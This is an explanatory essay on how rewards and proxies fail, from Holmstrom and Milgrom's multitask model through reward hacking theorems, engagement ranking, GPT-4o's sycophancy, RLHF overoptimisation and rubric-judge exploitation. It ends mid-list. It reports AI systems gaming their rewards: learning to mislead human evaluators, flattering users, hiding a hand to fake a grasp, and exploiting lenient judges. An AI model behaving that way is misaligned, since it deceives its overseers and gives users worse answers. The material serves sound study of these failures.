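If nobody can judge career advice for years, a designer may reward whatever part of the job shows results now. Employers have long done something similar. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, gives the example of universities, which hope professors will teach well but promote them mainly for publications. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. Economic theory helps to show when this approach is sensible and when it does harm.

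### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version of their model, a worker spends *a* hours on a task that the employer can measure and *b* hours on one that the employer can't. The employer sets a fixed wage and a rate of bonus:

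pay = fixed wage + rate × (output on the measured task + random error)

The worker finds both tasks equally tiring, so how tired they get depends only on the total, a + b. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that up to some point, say 10 hours, the worker is content to work for the fixed wage alone and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between the tasks.

With a rate of zero, the worker puts in 10 hours and splits them as the employer asks. With any positive rate, only time on the measured task earns extra money, so the worker moves every hour to that task and b falls to zero. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This is true even if the worker doesn't mind risk, although earlier theories had treated workers' dislike of risk as the main reason to keep bonuses small.

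How much the employer loses from the bonus depends on whether one part of the job can make up for the other. Suppose the value of the work is √(a × b), where a and b are the hours spent on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Five hours on each task gives a value of 5, while ten hours on the measured task alone gives 0. If the value is √a + √b instead, the same two schedules give 4.47 and 3.16, so the employer loses less than a third. A bonus might also persuade the worker to stay longer, but in this case it would take 20 hours on the measured task alone to match 10 hours split evenly. If the value is a + b, the employer loses nothing.

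Tasks often compete only partly for a worker's time. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and still does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus amounts to:

rate = value of an extra hour of measured work − hours of unmeasured work it displaces × value of each of those hours

Suppose an extra hour of drilling for the test is worth 10 to a school, and an hour of creative work is worth 30. If an hour of drilling displaces 12 minutes of creative work, the best reward rate for drilling is 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 per hour. If it displaces half an hour, the best rate is −5, and the school should discourage drilling even though it has some value. If drilling makes the creative lessons easier to teach, the best rate is above 10.

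The model fits some facts about real firms. The owner of a fast-food franchise typically keeps at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant in the same chain usually gets no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant's equipment and reputation decline, since the company bears that loss, whereas a franchise owner bears it personally. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage.

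A fixed wage has no equivalent in reinforcement learning, because an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. But a language model trained on human writing can often do a fair job before it receives any reward. Training such a model only lightly on the reward is probably the closest equivalent to a weak bonus.

### Goodhart's law

People often sum up these problems as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this can happen, all of which can affect a school test.

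Scores are partly luck, so a school that picks the highest scorers also picks the luckiest, who know somewhat less than their scores suggest. The usual link between scores and knowledge can also break down at extremes that nobody has seen before, for instance if pupils do nothing but practise old papers. Some things accompany high scores without causing knowledge, so a school gains little by increasing them. People who know the measure can also manipulate it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating.

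The law doesn't tell a designer how much harm to expect. Two mathematical results go further.

### A theorem about missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The reward depends on only some of the attributes. The agent keeps changing the world to raise its reward as far as it can, while the reward function stays fixed.

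The paper's example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The table uses illustrative starting values and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

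| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because revenue and engagement quality start out very low and take little to improve. It then falls below its starting point as the agent uses up the last of the diversity and well-being to gain slightly more revenue and engagement quality.

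In this example the harm stops when the missing attributes reach zero. The general theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when total value and total resource use are each sums over the attributes, and each further gain in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. When the requirement is met, fully optimising an incomplete reward ends below any given level of value, however low, provided some missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this requirement the guarantee fails.

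When a reward leaves out an attribute, the loss can depend heavily on how low that attribute can fall. Suppose the value is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, so that each further loss in *a* or *b* hurts more than the last, and *a* + *b* can be at most 0. At *a* = *b* = 0, the value is −2. An agent rewarded only for *a* will lower *b* as far as possible to raise *a*. The value then ends at about −3.1 if the minimum for *b* is −1, and about −148 if it is −5.

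Several of these assumptions often fail in practice. Many systems start with slack, so an agent can improve one thing without giving up another. For example, Amazon's stock-ordering agent, described earlier, cut stock with no detectable loss of revenue. Attributes may also be linked. Most pupils, for instance, can't do well in a mathematics exam without learning some mathematics. Developers also usually stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum, or revise the reward when they dislike the results.

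Stronger optimisation weakens some of these protections. An agent can use up the slack, and a more capable agent may find a way to separate attributes that used to go together, as when a pupil finds the answer sheet and scores well without learning the material.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does not assume limited resources. It is the source of the earlier result that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent may follow any policy, including partly random ones.

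"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackable and unhackable rewards with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. This reward ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

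If robots can act randomly, however, one can have a higher expected reward than another while being worth less to the owner. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first has an expected reward of 0.5 and the second has 0, but the first is worth 0.5 on average to the owner and the second is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a designer cannot rule out such cases by considering only policies that are almost certain to take one particular action in each situation, or only those that score nearly the highest possible reward. For any finite list of policies, though, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

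A hackable proxy may not lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of any two policies, including two that training would never produce. The reward for the attic and the bedroom is hackable in this sense, but an agent that fully optimises it cleans at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They point out that a dishwashing robot's reward might not account for a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Experiments and real cases are needed to find out how often hackable proxies lead to hacking.

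### Medical costs in place of medical need

The health programmes described earlier used predicted costs to decide which patients should get extra care. Choosing what their software should predict is much the same decision as choosing a reward, even though the software did not learn by reinforcement.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score from a widely used program. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

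Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One receives all of it, but the other has trouble getting appointments and receives only 60 percent, or $6,000. If the programme accepts anyone with predicted costs above $8,000, it accepts only the first patient. The second would have to need more than $13,300 of care to qualify.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one program at one academic medical centre, so the numbers may differ elsewhere. But any program that uses costs to measure need risks the same error where access to care is unequal.

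Giving such a program more information can make it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with programs that predict arrests to estimate who will commit crimes. Suppose two people have each been arrested four times. The police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth in the second's. The first person has probably committed about 8 offences and the second about 20.

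Suppose also that people's future offending tends to fall halfway between their own past record and an average of 10. The first person will then commit about 9 more offences and be arrested 4.5 times. The second will commit about 15 and be arrested 3 times. A program given their neighbourhoods predicts arrests better than one given only their arrest records, but it wrongly rates the first person as more likely to offend. The program with only the arrest records rates the two people equally, which is closer to the truth.

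Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. If, after accounting for the program's other information, a piece of information is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, leaving it out generally improves predictions of the true outcome. A designer can check the first link in the data but usually has to guess the second. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 real arrests, they had to simulate who went on to offend, because no record of undetected crime exists.

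### Engagement in place of what users value

Social media companies rank posts largely by how likely each user is to react to them. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, scored each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on it for two minutes. These reactions are plentiful and easy to record, but people also react to posts they would rather not see.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how much engagement and user satisfaction differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated every tweet in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

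The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about that side. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranking did improve the outcome Twitter measured, since the company's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site.

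Engagement seems to work reasonably well as a proxy for most tweets but badly for political ones, which people often react to because they are annoyed.

A newer study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap. It surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those accounts' posts, the values that the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

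Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up less than 7 percent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a 2 percent chance of a reply counts as much as a 54 percent chance of a like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the misalignment, and a repeat of their study found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

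Asking people what they want also has side effects. Milli and colleagues surveyed users about roughly 20 tweets each and re-ranked the tweets by their answers. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since users might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more to choose from.

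### Thumbs-up in place of good advice

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the resulting model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

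OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the honest answer when w is below one third and the flattering one when w is above it. A designer who raises w a little at a time might see no problem until it passes one third.

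OpenAI has not published the actual weights. Besides the ratings, it blamed changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and the addition of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and started to withdraw it on Monday.

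In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but less with bad advice that they never recognise as bad.

### Stopping early and correcting often

The proxy in each of these cases was useful up to a point. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and medical costs tend to rise with illness. Some researchers therefore think that a designer can use an imperfect proxy safely by optimising it only lightly or revising it regularly.

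*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this idea into its definition of reward hacking. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and treats a quantity as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy, so an imperfect proxy does not always lead to reward hacking.

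The correlation also guarantees some improvement while the agent stays close to the base policy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8 under that policy, and both use a scale on which the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The proxy is then 0.8 times the true reward plus 0.6 times something uncorrelated with it. Let D measure how far training has moved the agent's behaviour from the base policy (formally, D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence). The uncorrelated part can rise by at most D on average, which gives:

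gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − 0.6 × D) / 0.8

If D is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If D is 3 and the proxy has risen by 1.5, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. As training continues, the agent usually has to change its behaviour more for each further gain in the proxy, and eventually the bound no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

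Experiments have given mixed results. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Reward models, which learn from human judgements, can fail in the same way when over-optimised. Stopping optimisation early works only if the designer can tell when the collapse is near, which can't be seen from the proxy reward alone.

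Regular correction has stronger support in theory. In the feed example, rewarding revenue and engagement quality is right at the start, when those two attributes are easy to improve, and becomes wrong only after all four attributes reach 5. Someone who checks the feed at that point and stops the agent keeps the best possible value, 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep improving the outcome by repeatedly rewarding the attributes that matter most at the time, relative to how hard they are to improve. They also prove that the process reaches the best possible outcome if the person always rewards the highest- and lowest-ranked attributes on this measure together and the agent leaves all the others unchanged.

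The first of these proofs assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. Both assume that the agent lets the person change its reward. The person must also be able to judge the attributes the reward leaves out well enough to know which now matter most. An occasional judgement is easier to get than a measurement at every step of training, which is the main reason to think correction can work when no one can specify a complete reward.

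Social media companies already do some of this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the participants agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer surveys about posts and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. This is the participants' shared opinion, based on inside experience rather than a published experiment. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so engagement still dominates the rankings.

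Correction also helped in the other two cases. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the risk program. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and now plans to block a release based on testers' doubts, even when the numbers look good.

How quickly people corrected each problem depended on who could see it. Many ChatGPT users could recognise flattery when they read it, but a patient whom the risk program passed over could not know that an equally sick patient had received a higher score.

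## Can human or AI judgement supply the missing measure?

Developers turn people's ability to recognise good work into a reward in two main ways. They ask people to compare examples of a program's behaviour and train a neural network to predict their choices, or they write a list of criteria for a good answer and have a language model check whether an answer meets each one.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

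Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices to train agents in video games and simulated robots. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the system cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls it a tie.
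3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment a reward, so that the clips people choose have higher totals.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible, which produces new behaviour to compare.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives the two clips, the rule is:

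P(person chooses clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess rating systems convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in the same way. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random, which lowers the 73 percent to 71.

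Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under this rule. The rewards change a lot when a person picks the clip that was predicted to lose, and hardly change when the person picks the predicted winner.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. This took less than an hour of human time and 900 comparisons, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes as 900 bits of feedback. On eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward function, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results in video games were more mixed.

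People have to keep comparing clips as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In three of nine games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. People who are still comparing clips can mark down a new exploit soon after it appears.

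### Stuck at the top of the ladder

People usually prefer a clip of a robot walking towards treasure to one of it walking away, even though it reaches nothing in either clip. Van Roy uses this example to show a weakness in the choice rule, which counts only the reward inside each clip. Neither clip contains any, so the rule gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The reward model can match people's real choices only by rewarding movement towards the treasure.

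The same weakness probably explains why the agent mentioned earlier stayed at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer a clip of the player on the top rung to one of the player on the floor, because the ladder leads to a key. To predict this, the reward model has to give the first clip a total reward about 2.2 higher, since e^2.2 is about 9, the ratio of 90 to 10. The agent can then collect the extra 2.2 every 1.7 seconds, the length of a clip, by standing on the top rung. Finishing the level would end this reward.

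Marklund and colleagues give this explanation and trace the run to experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. The contractors had instructions to judge only what they could see in each clip, but they still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting "reward pits" trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, people also marked down clips in which the player died, although deaths carry no penalty in the game, and this made the agent passive. They also mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of clips, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in this one.

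Marklund and colleagues also study how far means can be confused with ends when people compare single moves from the same state and choose by long-run prospects. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward for each state equals the state's value (the future reward expected from it) plus a constant. In the three-state example described earlier, with a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the common state, the worst policy is optimal under this fitted reward whenever the prize is above about 1.02.

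*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a different choice rule, which adds the value of the clip's final position to the rewards inside the clip. The model can then attribute the preference for the top rung to what comes next, and give the rung itself no reward. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can in principle work out people's goals under this rule even if people are wrong about what leads where. In practice the model may not fully separate reward from the value of the final position, and in the three-state example even a small error can trap the agent.

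### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so it makes mistakes even if every choice was sensible. Training against the reward model then tends to find the answers it overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured how the large model's score changed.

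The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model rates highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then follows a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from the language model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that rise. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a true score of only 0.66, although the reward model rates the answers chosen this way more highly. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

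Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that answers from these models also improve and then get worse, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem.

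Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is roughly:

greatest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K = d² is how far training may move the model. Once K exceeds log M, moving the model further brings no more real improvement and may make it worse. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise raising K in line with log M.

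They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable score, and it held even when random noise reversed a third of the choices. Taken literally, it means that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A formula that uses log M instead of the square root of log M fits almost as well and would require only a million. Under either formula, buying more comparisons soon becomes an expensive way to improve the reward.

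### When the evaluator is wrong

In these experiments, the model that supplies the choices is right by definition, but real people have consistent blind spots. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened this behaviour.

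In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with language models trained on human judgements, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave people roughly three to ten minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

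Nobody had told the models to mislead, but a wrong answer that looks right earns the same approval as a right one, and on hard questions it may be easier to produce. El and Zou's experiments with simulated shoppers and voters, described earlier, suggested the same problem a year later, as did the flattery that thumbs-up ratings encouraged in GPT-4o.

People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but evaluators who produce training data usually work quickly too. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on each choice.

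### Turning criteria into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a weight for each. With a rubric, the evaluator doesn't have to form one overall impression, and other people can see what earns reward. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the faults. The reward is the points earned divided by the total available.

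Suppose someone asks an assistant about a sudden, severe headache, and the assistant tells them in plain words to go to hospital, especially if they have a fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's decision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs | 3 | No, only fever | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
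| States a diagnosis as certain | −2 | No | 2 |

The answer earns 9 of the 12 points, so its reward is 0.75.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of training with training on a judge's single overall rating, using medical and science questions. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reassuring. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, so a model that has only learned to satisfy rubrics could do well on it.

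### Judges that give credit too easily

If the judge in the headache example had accepted fever alone for the second criterion, the reward would have been 1 instead of 0.75. A model in training can learn which shortcuts its judge accepts.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this by training the same small language model with different judges. They compared each judge with a panel of three leading models that was not used in training. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of criteria for medical answers and 76 percent for science. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent for both.

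Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that, according to the training judge, the model had just begun to satisfy. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

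With the weaker judge, the reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. By the end, the model was mostly learning to get credit it did not deserve. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. In about 36 percent of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted one part of a multi-part criterion, as with the fever and the stiff neck. In 35 percent it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

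A judge may also favour features that have nothing to do with the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such biases separately by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The trained model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments.

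How soon hacking began seems to depend on whether the feature the judge favoured was already correlated with good answers. In the instruction-following experiments, early answers that used the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and hacking began at about step 116. Answers containing self-praise were less likely to be good, and hacking began only at about step 478. A short training run could therefore look safe even when the judge has a serious bias.

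The planted biases also lowered the model's performance. Ordinary rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The two runs differed only in the bonus, so this is better evidence of causation than a comparison between two different judges.

### Failures that the rubric does not list

An answer to the headache question could recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller and still score 1, because no line in the rubric mentions doses. A more accurate judge would not help, because 1 is the correct score under that rubric.

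Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge on 86 percent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when it did not.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by about one point. The science model trained with the stronger judge came closer to matching the untrained model, but the panel still preferred its answers only 38 percent of the time.

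The make-up of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9 percent went to checking that statements were true or that faults were absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 52 to 50 percent. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

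Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a model can earn more reward by adding relevant-sounding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics, so the evidence for it is only correlational. They also trained each model only once.

The result casts some doubt on HealthBench too. About 76 percent of the weight in its rubrics also goes to criteria that reward including content. The medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without a rubric. A higher HealthBench score, including the gain Gunjal and colleagues reported, may partly reflect answers that are longer and more complete but not better overall.

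### Making rubrics harder to exploit

The obvious remedy is a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But cost is an obstacle, because the judge has to read every answer at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one they trained with.

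They tried to get better results from the cheap judge by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion wouldn't be rewarded every time. All the answers to a question are scored on the same reduced list, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

Without this method, the stronger judge's score for a model trained on science rubrics reached 67.5 percent on a separate set of questions, then fell about 22 points by step 600. With half the criteria left out, the score peaked at 69.8 percent and fell about 16 points. The method raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4. The gain in medicine was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1.

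Random omission therefore slows the decline but does not stop it. Ending the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5, well above the late average with random omission. But it is hard to know when the peak has come, because the cheap judge's score keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate this without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate the probability that the same model would assign to those answers without the rubric. These probabilities rise as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. When they stop rising, training has probably stopped helping. In each of the four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

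Many rubrics contain several nearly identical criteria, which makes random omission less effective. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups, which further improved the stronger judge's score. But giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than ordinary training.

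Other researchers change the criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and turn the differences into new criteria. They report gains of up to 8 percent over fixed rubrics. The method should help with unforeseen failures, provided the model making the comparison notices them.

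A rubric can also guide a model temporarily during training. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou and colleagues put some of the criteria in the model's instructions early in training and gradually remove them. This more than doubled a small model's HealthBench score. But the method mainly helps a model find good answers, and a gain on HealthBench can't show whether it also prevents the model from exploiting the rubric.

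### An opinion instead of a reading

A human or AI judge reads the answer it scores, so the wording can raise the score without making the answer more useful. Reward models have the same weakness indirectly, because they learn from people whom the wording has already influenced. An electricity meter's reading, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a cooling system's controller writes in its log.

Agents can also interfere with natural measures, as the programs that falsified their timings did. But engineers could settle those cases by timing the programs again in a way they couldn't affect. When judges with and without a rubric disagree about a medical answer, their judgements can usually be checked only against another opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The panel is therefore a reasonable reference,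 but experts often disagree.

Unlike most natural measures, judgement can take in things nobody thought to count. A bookkeeping program would record a payment for an unrequested invoice as income, while a person reading the invoice would object. Judgement can therefore be useful even on tasks that have a natural measure.

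## Do AI systems improve faster on tasks whose results can be measured?

A program can check the answer to a sum instantly, while human judges are expensive and AI judges are easy to fool. Many researchers believe this explains why language models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. If they are right, that progress is a poor guide to progress on tasks that a program can't easily check, such as giving advice or planning research.

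### Practising against an automatic check

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made training on verifiable rewards widely known. DeepSeek began with a language model that had learned only to continue text, and gave it problems with known answers. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
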